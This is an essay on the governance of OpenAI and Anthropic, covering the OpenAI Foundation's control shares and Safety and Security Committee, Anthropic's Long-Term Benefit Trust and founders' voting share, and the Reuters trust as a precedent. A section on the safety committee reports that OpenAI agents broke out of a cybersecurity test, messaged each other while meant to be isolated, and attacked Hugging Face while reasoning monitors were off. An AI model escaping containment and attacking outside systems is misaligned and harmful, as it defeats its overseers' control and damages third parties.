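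The Foundation's ordinary shares do help protect directors once it has appointed them. At the start, investors needed 90 per cent of the votes not held by the Foundation to remove a director. If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, they would need only two-thirds. Dilution also lowers the threshold, but by less. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the Foundation's share fell to 22.3 per cent if all of that money bought new stock. Investors would then need about 86 per cent of the other votes.

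The Foundation's stake has gained value while shrinking as a percentage. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed share at about $30 billion. OpenAI valued it at $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and a 22.3 per cent stake at a company valuation of $852 billion is worth about $190 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that the Foundation's total of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including its rights to further shares, made it the largest charity in the United States. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued before the deal closed that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

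This wealth gives the Foundation a financial interest in the decisions it supervises. If it halted a release and OpenAI's valuation fell by 10%, the Foundation's stake would lose about $19 billion on paper. Its directors must put the mission first, but they could sincerely believe that $19 billion in grants would serve the mission better than a delay.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's value rises enough. Not For Private Gain describes the condition as a tenfold rise in value within 15 years and worries that it rewards speed. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes it as a share price more than ten times higher "after 15 years", which requires average growth of about 16.6 per cent a year. If only the price at the end counts, the Foundation gains nothing from reaching the target early, and the warrant is a weaker reason to hurry than the coalition suggests.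 OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would bring.

The Foundation could end its control voluntarily, because the memorandum lets its board decide to give up the Class N stock. The list of events that require notice doesn't mention giving up the stock, but it does include a change of control, and giving up the stock would almost certainly count as one. This is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. A future board could argue that investors would pay well for an ordinary company and that the money would do more good than the power to appoint directors. The main protection is the attorneys general, who could challenge the decision as a breach of the directors' duty to the mission.

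### The mission-only rule and the committee that can halt releases

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance several interests, but OpenAI's charter makes an exception for "safety and security issues". On these, directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. For example, if releasing a model a month early would earn billions but add to the danger, directors may not count the money in favour of the release.

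The rule is narrower than the arrangement it replaced, which put the mission ahead of profit in everything. Its scope is also unclear because, as Bracy points out, the charter does not define safety and security. The memorandum partly clarifies the scope by including every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role, so the committee can apparently bring a subject under the rule by taking it up. Not For Private Gain faults the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission.

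A breach would be hard to prove because the rule forbids acting for a particular reason, and directors who wanted the revenue could give a different reason for the same decision. They might argue, some of them perhaps sincerely, that an early release serves the mission by keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the PBC. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a PBC director but may attend all PBC board meetings. The committee can demand measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

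Outsiders cannot tell how far that right extends, because it depends on the contract and a September 2024 resolution, and OpenAI has published neither. The Foundation and the PBC could also agree to amend the contract, but they would have to send the attorney general any material amendment promptly and notify him before materially changing the committee's authority.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

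When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, to both boards, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

The attorneys general had required a second Foundation-only director within a year. OpenAI met this condition on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board. At OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether an AI model might threaten its makers. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов,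 2026) reports that he also joined the safety committee. When he was appointed, Christiano wrote that he saw a substantial risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce it to an acceptable level.

*OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment satisfied the condition but calls it the bare minimum and suggests it may have been made for public relations. The appointment still gave the committee a member who knows the technology well and had publicly criticised the company he was to oversee.

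Christiano's appointment changes little in a vote of the full Foundation board. If all eleven directors vote and a simple majority decides, removing a PBC director takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano have two, so at least four people who sit on both boards would have to agree to dismiss a colleague or themselves. The memorandum requires directors with two roles to take annual training on which duties they owe to which body, which may reduce confusion but will not make a director vote to give up a seat.

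Six of the ten directors who were serving before Christiano joined also have business connections with OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Vélez and Vince lead companies that are OpenAI customers. Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's suppliers and partners. The PBC must have a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who is independent. If the test is only whether a director is an employee or manager, all of them except Altman pass.

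The Class N stock might still be useful to directors who put the company first. It protects them from Microsoft and from bidders, because nobody else can appoint their replacements. In February 2025, after Elon Musk's offer for OpenAI, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering giving the nonprofit special powers to fend off a hostile takeover. Any special share risks entrenching directors. Not For Private Gain warns that if most Foundation directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the power to appoint and remove directors mostly strengthens them against large shareholders.

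### Kolter's testimony and the attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He reported no pushback from the company.

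Kolter said under oath that the committee has delayed models. But his evidence leaves out which models, for how long and why, and it is unclear whether the delays came before or after October 2025. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the delays did it little harm. Nobody outside the company can yet say how it would respond if the committee blocked its main product for six months.

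In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI took a week to realise that its systems were responsible.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the test. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that should have read the agents' reasoning were not running on the test.

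OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told the committee about these events before the attack. If the committee knew, it showed poor judgement in letting the tests continue. Otherwise, its sources of information were inadequate, and the memorandum does little to fix that. Kolter is entitled to the safety information that managers share with the PBC's board, but this does not help if they do not tell the board either.

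The power to halt a release was irrelevant, because the agents escaped during testing. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could presumably have demanded safer tests. But a few part-time directors could hardly have spotted the problem themselves when the engineers closest to it missed its significance. Anthropic and Meta have also had models break into other organisations' systems, so the attack does not prove that OpenAI's structure is worse than theirs. Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable, and the dates give that view some support.

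After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. By 11 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to Сизов. In November the company began letting outside specialists assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four groups. These assessors could give the committee the independent information it seems to have lacked, if their findings reach its members without passing through managers first.

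### The September criticisms and the missing report

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI against twenty conditions from the agreements with the attorneys general. It rated five as met, eight as presumably met and three as possibly breached: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

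The complaint about staff is the most practical. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but the coalition found no public sign that it employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation also still had no chief executive in September. However, the memorandum requires the PBC to provide reasonable support without charge, and the Foundation's board decides how much is reasonable if the PBC and the Foundation disagree, so the board can already get staff for the committee if it lacks them.

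So far the Foundation has been more visible as a donor. It pledged in March to give away at least $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Its earlier commitment of $25 billion has no timetable. A lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff working on safety research. Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC "ensures safety". The question was about research, which the Foundation does not need to do itself, but the description was still odd because Taylor chairs the Foundation and its committee can overrule the company on safety.

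The coalition also criticised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. The version in force in September dated from April 2025, so it did not describe the new structure or the committee's power to require a halt. OpenAI had promised an update in August.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered these criticisms point by point, though Christiano's appointment dealt with one of them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose lawyers helped write the assessment, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September (최, 2026, *올트먼 "AI 안전 확신 들 때까지 오픈AI IPO 추진 안해"*). The group wants the company to improve how it trains, tests and monitors its models. The California attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

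The PBC must also report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first report seemed due by late October 2026, but none appears to have been published by 4 December. The memorandum sets no exact date, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the year. The delay matters because much else about the arrangement is private. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what counts as a safety decision, when the committee has intervened and what it knew before the attack.

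### Plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI had filed initial paperwork for a listing by July 2026, according to Bracy. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). On 29 September, however, Altman told reporters that he wanted a listing someday but did not want "to put additional pressure right now" (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT maker wants to be the app store for AI*).

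Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in early November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of that year, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped in a larger sale at a higher price.

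A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation keeps its rights as long as it holds the Class N stock. OpenAI would also need the Foundation's approval to create a new class of shares that could vote in director elections. But underwriters and large investors could press for changes as a condition of buying, much as investors pressed OpenAI to remove the profit caps. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

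EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations to which Bracy belongs, has asked the SEC to make OpenAI fully disclose the risks of its structure before it sells shares. Disclosure would serve the public as well as investors. OpenAI would have to explain in a prospectus who controls the company, and the prospectus could also reveal the terms of the warrant and of the committee's approval right, which OpenAI has so far kept private.

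## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and non-voting stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI was still delaying its listing. Two small groups share control of Anthropic. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of its directors. The seven founders jointly direct a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, so they can outvote everyone who bought stock in the offering combined. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and added the founders' share in the two months before the listing.

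### The trust as Anthropic designed it in 2023

In an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's announcement of the trust, explained that the founders thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because the law allows such a company's directors to weigh the public's interests but gives the public no way to make them do so. Anthropic therefore created the trust as a new kind of stockholder, to which most directors would eventually be accountable.

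The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five voting trustees, and a Delaware trust institution handles some administration. Most trusts hold property for beneficiaries, who can sue the trustees, but Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead. Its aim is the company's own mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects, so they may not ignore investors. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must disregard stockholders' financial interests on safety questions.

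The trust's power comes from its Class T shares, which let it elect and remove directors. At first it could fill one of five board seats, then two, then three. The right to fill a third seat was due by May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The trust gained this right in November 2024. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before certain major actions, but the trustees cannot veto those actions. For example, the company's charter gives them five days' notice before a transfer of stock carrying half the votes or more.

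Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, the trustees cannot delay a model. Anthropic said it did not expect them to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. They can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs to protect customers' confidential information or when the effort would be far out of proportion to the benefit.

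### The stockholders' override and the charge that the trust was powerless

Anthropic said it expected the trustees to agree most changes to the trust with either the board or the other stockholders. But it included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues wrote that this protected stockholders against the trustees, and that the required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. Neither account gave the size of this majority.

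Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, focused on this omission in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that if a few investors held much of the stock, they might easily reach the threshold. They might not need to use the power, because trustees who knew about it could avoid doing anything stockholders disliked. He took Anthropic's refusal to publish the trust agreement as a sign that the details would look bad.

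In 2024 he obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and quoted the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change either by voting in three separate groups, each of which had to agree, or by voting in one pool that excluded the trust's own stock. Preferred stock, which appears in two of the groups, is the kind that investors in private companies usually buy. Series A was an early round of it.

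| Approval needed to change the trust's powers in the charter | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Separate groups: Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Separate groups: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Or one pool: all voting stock except Class T | 75% | 85% |
| In either case: the board of directors | 75% | 75% |

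The founders had a veto over the first route. From November 2025, if all seven held equal amounts of voting common stock, six of them had to agree, because five would have had only 71 per cent. On the second route, anyone with more than 15 per cent of the pool could block a change.

The board requirement protected the trust better than either stockholder vote. On a board of five, 75 per cent means four votes, so once the trust had filled its three seats, an amendment would need votes from at least two of the trust's directors. The trustees could also remove any director they thought likely to support an amendment. This protection is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of a failsafe that works without the trustees. Stein-Perlman suggested that the description might refer to the unpublished trust agreement, which could contain a separate, easier way to make changes.

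He had also worried about a clause that lets the company, and groups of long-standing stockholders with enough equity, enforce the trust. Someone he consulted said such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. This makes sense because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue on its behalf, so someone else must be named to hold the trustees to their duty. After trying to work out who held which shares, he tentatively called the charter's thresholds very reasonable, though he still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

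Others thought the override was an advantage. Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, and a key difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Trustees who choose their own successors may become incompetent or pursue their own projects, and somebody should be able to stop them. Investors with a lawful way to do so also have less reason to use the informal pressure that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. But this argument works only if the threshold is too high for investors to use the override whenever safety costs them money.

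The trust was slow to use its power. It was due to choose its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. The trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, but Anthropic did not say that trust-appointed directors made up a majority until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. Kreps left the board on 22 May. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust, his departure left three trust appointees among six directors. The public record does not show that stockholders prevented the trust from acting sooner.

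### Five classes of stock at the listing

On 24 September 2026, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* relayed a report that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve a new share structure. The structure was modelled on the one that keeps the founders of Palantir, a data company, in control. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that, according to the prospectus, the structure has no direct precedent among public companies.

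| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |

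The general vote covers most questions put to stockholders, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. The trust's directors fill a majority of the authorised seats. On a board of seven, the number of directors Anthropic had before Kreps left, the trust chooses four and the founders can choose the other three through the general vote.

Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated to OpenAI's Class N stock. Bercea reports in *Anthropic IPO*, citing the final prospectus, that Amazon holds Class N shares equal to 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock. Seven companies, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of Class N alongside the offering. Some of these companies also sell Anthropic computing power under very large contracts, which the share classes do not restrict.

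A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon cannot gain votes by transferring stock to a subsidiary. It could try to sell to a friendly buyer who would vote as it wished under a side arrangement, but the extra votes could not decide a general election while Class F exists.

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price of $83, they were worth about $70 billion. If these shares carried votes, whoever ran the fund would have a sizeable bloc of votes at Anthropic's meetings.

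### How the founders' share counts

Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that examined the final prospectus, explains that Anthropic recalculates the Class F share's weight for each vote so that it always equals 50.1 per cent of the total. If A is the number of Class A votes, Class F has A × 50.1 ÷ 49.9 votes, or about 1.004A.

When Class A has 10 billion votes, Class F has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issued another 2 billion Class A shares, Class F would have about 12.05 billion votes. Low turnout increases the founders' advantage. If holders of only half of the 10 billion Class A shares voted, Class F would supply two-thirds of the votes cast.

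The share belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each member has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority usually decides, although some decisions need more. Any four can therefore direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The other three founders would lose even if every Class A shareholder sided with them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, are siblings, and they need two more votes for a majority. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

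If the founders cannot form a majority, Class F generally follows the split among Class A votes, provided that enough of them vote. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three. If Class A holders cast 6 billion votes for a proposal and 2 billion against, 75 per cent of the Class F votes count in favour and 25 per cent against, so the Class A result stands.

The founders would still have some influence in that case through their Class A shares, which each founder can vote independently. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder's personal holding carries 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the offering. If all seven agree, they control about 61 per cent of the general vote while owning roughly 13 per cent of the company's stock.

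The gap between the founders' votes and their financial stake will probably widen. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity. If they all did so now and the number of shares stayed at 13.22 billion, they would together own about 2.5 per cent of the company and keep the Class F vote. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away as much as 98 per cent and still take part in that vote. If all seven gave away that much, they would together own about 0.25 per cent.

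A founder who has given away most of their shares has less reason to choose profit over safety, which is an argument for the arrangement. But they also lose less if they run the company badly than a founder with a large stake, such as Elon Musk, who owns nearly half of SpaceX.

Founders can also give away stock and keep its votes. Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold gifts for later distribution to charities. These shares are a tiny fraction of the total, but similar terms on larger gifts would let the founders keep voting the Class A stock they gave away.

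### What happens as founders leave

As founders leave, fewer people are needed to control the share. The table assumes that the majority is counted among the members who remain.

| Founders remaining | Founders who can direct Class F | Can they tie? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | No |

Two people could therefore direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote once four founders had left. Class F does not end until there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. According to Libnanews, Anthropic then takes back the share without payment after a further 450 days, so the whole process takes about 18 months. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

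Class F has no expiry date, so it could last for decades if three founders keep their places. CNA said in September that three founders also had to keep a minimum number of shares, but Lichtenberg's 98 per cent figure suggests this minimum is easy to meet.

After Class F ends, Class A shareholders elect the directors the trust does not choose and decide other general questions. Financial Express's percentages imply about 7.4 billion Class A shares, so roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's stock is non-voting. If those proportions held and the Class N holders had not sold, someone could control the general vote with about 28 per cent of the company.

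Such a buyer would still not control the board while the trust kept its Class T share. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with one group standing for election each year. This slows any attempt to replace directors. The delay would matter most if the trust had also lost its share, because a bidder could then take a majority of the board by winning two yearly elections.

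### Who can overrule the trust now

The prospectus allows for Class T to disappear or pass to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission. The stated reason, as quoted by Reuters, is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but without the trust, nobody independent of investors and founders would be choosing them.

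The thresholds in the earlier charter could not continue unchanged because they depended on preferred stock, which investors normally exchange for common stock when a company goes public. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the October public filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, but the opening list of takeaways where he says this does not give the size of the vote required. Libnanews says only that the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment.

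Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on limited matters, give employees a special role. Mowshowitz says the number issued is almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most weight. These employees may care more about the mission than other staff do, but they also work for the founders, who can promote or dismiss them.

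The support the founders need from other shareholders depends heavily on the size of the required majority. This illustration uses the general vote and leaves out Class E, so it does not describe the prospectus's actual rule. The founders have about 61.3 per cent when they all agree. At a two-thirds threshold, they would need about 5.4 points more, or roughly one in seven of the remaining Class A votes, which employees might supply. At 85 per cent, they would need more than three in five of those votes, so they would probably need many outside investors too. Extra votes from Class E would make either threshold easier to reach.

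If Mowshowitz is right, the listing changed who can threaten the trust. Critics had worried that Amazon, Google or a group of venture investors might assemble a supermajority. Outside investors now have less than half of the general vote and would presumably need the founders' help to reach one, so the investor "kill switch" that Fortune described in June has passed mainly to insiders.

The insiders may eventually lose that power, however. Class E expires when Class F does, and the founders then lose their guaranteed majority. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trust's formal power would therefore be greatest after the founders have gone, but Anthropic may make its most dangerous decisions well before then.

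### How the trustees are chosen and the vacant seat

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the serving trustees have chosen new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, which make it easy for the others to drop a trustee who is not doing the work, but also one who dissents.

According to Stein-Perlman, the first group of trustees had two specialists in AI safety: Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. By the summer of 2024, the trust had not replaced either of them.

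By mid-2026 the trust had only three members: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on national security, became the fourth in October. One of the five seats was still empty when Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October.

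Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trust was well equipped to consider foreign policy and economic disruption but less well equipped to judge whether AI systems might escape human control. Mowshowitz similarly calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Experience of running institutions helps the trustees with their main job, which is choosing directors. But they also have to recognise when a director is wrong about a technical danger, and that would be easier with a specialist among them. They could appoint one to the vacant seat.

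A vacancy also reduces the number of trustees someone would have to win over to control the trust. If the trustees decide by majority, that number is three when all five seats are filled, and it was two when the trust had three members. Nobody can buy these votes on the stock market, and trustees have no shares in Anthropic to protect. Someone seeking control would have to influence the trustees personally or shape the choice of their successors. Anthropic's executives are best placed to shape that choice, because the trustees must consult them.

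### Protection from outsiders and from the founders

The division of power works very well against an outside buyer, who could acquire every Class A share on the market and still have less than half of the general vote. Spreading the shares among nominees, which defeats a voting cap, would not help the buyer, because the founders keep their 50.1 per cent however many holders share the rest. A merger would ordinarily need approval from both the board and the stockholders, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block one.

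The same features protect the people already in charge. The prospectus acknowledges that the structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted takeover or remove directors, according to UA.News. It also warns that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* argues that the trust and the founders' shares both concentrate long-term control at the top. Anthropic answers that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

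Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect most of its board. Controlled companies do not need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on its nominating committee. Oddly, a trust meant to be independent of management makes this possible. The trustees do not have to follow the committee's advice, but Amodei now helps select candidates for a board that is supposed to supervise her and her brother.

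Daniela Amodei may also hold one of the trust's own seats. Kingston at first assumed that the fourth director Anthropic counted as a trust appointee in April was Chris Liddell, a former White House official, but later decided that Daniela Amodei was more likely. Mowshowitz, too, calls one of the Class T seats "trickier" than the others. If Daniela Amodei does hold a trust seat, she and the three directors elected by the founders' votes would form a majority of the seven-member board, and the trust would have to replace her to regain a majority.

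The trust still gives Anthropic a way to remove its chief executive against his will, which SpaceX lacks. If the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei was taking unacceptable risks, they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. But they could replace any Class T directors unwilling to act, and the new majority could dismiss him. Class F has no vote on those seats, so the founders could not use it to keep him in office.

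The founders could respond by asking employees to help them overrule the trust, or staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. That seems too confident. The trust is one step further from management than OpenAI's board was, but that would not prevent a walkout. Trustees who expected to lose such a fight might decide not to start one. Stein-Perlman saw the same danger in the stockholders' override in 2024.

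## Trust ownership outside AI: Reuters and the Danish foundation-owned companies

Anthropic created its trust in 2023 and the OpenAI Foundation has had its present powers only since 2025, so there is little evidence of how either would respond to a deal that managers and investors both wanted. The trustees of the news agency Reuters faced such a deal in 2007. They had enforced a rule for more than twenty years that kept every shareholder below 15 per cent, but they exempted a Canadian family company that took 53 per cent. Denmark offers more evidence, because charitable foundations there control hundreds of companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, and economists have compared such companies with others.

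### The Founders Share and the 15 per cent limit

In 1941 Reuters belonged to the Press Association, a British news agency owned by newspapers. The Press Association wanted to sell half the shares in Reuters to other newspaper proprietors, at a time when governments were censoring news and spreading propaganda. The shareholders therefore agreed on rules called the Reuters Trust Principles. The first was that Reuters should never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction". Others required Reuters to keep its news free from bias and to spend enough to remain a leading news business.

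This agreement bound only its signatories. In 1984 the newspapers listed Reuters in London and on the Nasdaq, where anyone could buy shares without signing it. The newspapers set up Reuters Founders Share Company to protect the principles after the listing, according to a history by the company under its later name, Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018). The company held a single special share, the Founders Share, and its directors, called trustees, had to use that share to uphold the principles.

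The Thomson Corporation (2007), the Canadian information company that later bought Reuters, described the two defences when it announced the deal. The first was a holding cap, which barred anyone from having an interest in 15 per cent or more of the shares. Anyone who reached that level had to sell the excess and lost their votes until they did. The second was the Founders Share, which let the trustees cast as many votes as they needed to pass or defeat any resolution if they believed that someone, together with any associates, controlled or was seeking to control 30 per cent of the votes. The trustees could also defeat any change to the rules that protected the principles.

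The second defence dealt with the usual weakness of a cap, which is that friendly investors can act together while each stays just under it. To use the Founders Share against such a group, the trustees only had to believe that its members were associates seeking control. They did not have to prove a secret agreement, which is much harder.

Four days after the listing, Reuters' chairman, Sir Denis Hamilton, promised that the trustees would ensure "no marauder will get control", according to *End of an era* on The Baron, a website about Reuters edited by one of its former managers. In *Principles and power*, an interview on the same site, the trustees' chairman Uffe Ellemann-Jensen recalled an early test involving Rupert Murdoch, the newspaper owner and Reuters director, who had built up a stake of more than 15 per cent around the time of the listing. The trustees told Murdoch that they would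 sell the excess if he did not, and that he might get a better price by selling it himself, so he sold it.

Ellemann-Jensen had heard this from his predecessor, Pehr Gyllenhammar. Trustees must leave after 15 years and Gyllenhammar retired at the end of 2012, so he probably wasn't a trustee in the 1980s either. The Founders Share Company's history doesn't name Murdoch, but it says the trustees defeated attacks on Reuters' independence by refusing to relax the limit.

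### Why the trustees exempted the Thomson family

In May 2007 Thomson agreed to buy Reuters for about £8.7 billion in cash and shares. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, controlled about 70 per cent of Thomson and would own about 53 per cent of the combined business, more than three times the 15 per cent limit. The trustees could have blocked the deal, according to Newswatch's *Reuters trustees say sale won’t hurt journalism* (2007), but they supported it and agreed to exempt Woodbridge from both that limit and the 30 per cent threshold for as long as the Thomson family controlled it. Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007) reported that unions accused Reuters of "riding a coach and horses through the trust's principles".

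The trustees gave two main reasons for agreeing. First, they trusted the buyer. The family had owned many newspapers and was known for letting them speak independently, and Woodbridge promised to use its votes to support the principles. Second, Reuters was short of money. Ellemann-Jensen recalled that French Impressionist paintings hung on the boardroom floor at his first trustees' meeting, in 2001 or soon after. By the next meeting the paintings were gone, and by the one after that Reuters had sold the building. He argued that Reuters could no longer meet the principle about resources, and that it "would continue down the drain" if the trustees had refused.

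Nelson Graves, writing in The Baron, doubted this account. Reuters' chief executive, Tom Glocer, had praised "strong revenue growth" in the first half of 2007, and Graves suggested that the trustees had put survival ahead of independence only with hindsight. That goes too far, because Gyllenhammar said on the day of the agreement that the deal would support Reuters' "strength, integrity and sustainability". Six months of growth is also weak evidence that Reuters could compete with Bloomberg for decades. But Thomson offered about 43 per cent more than Reuters' earlier share price, which it would hardly have done for a company close to failure, so the trustees probably had more time to look for alternatives than Ellemann-Jensen implied.

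The trustees would also have been alone in refusing the deal. Reuters' board recommended it, and holders of 99.84 per cent of the shares voted in 2008 backed it, according to Thomson Reuters (2008). The trustees were the directors of Reuters Founders Share Company, whose founding document, according to the company's filing, required them to secure compliance with the principles "in the opinion of the Company". They therefore did not have to persuade anyone else that the deal complied.

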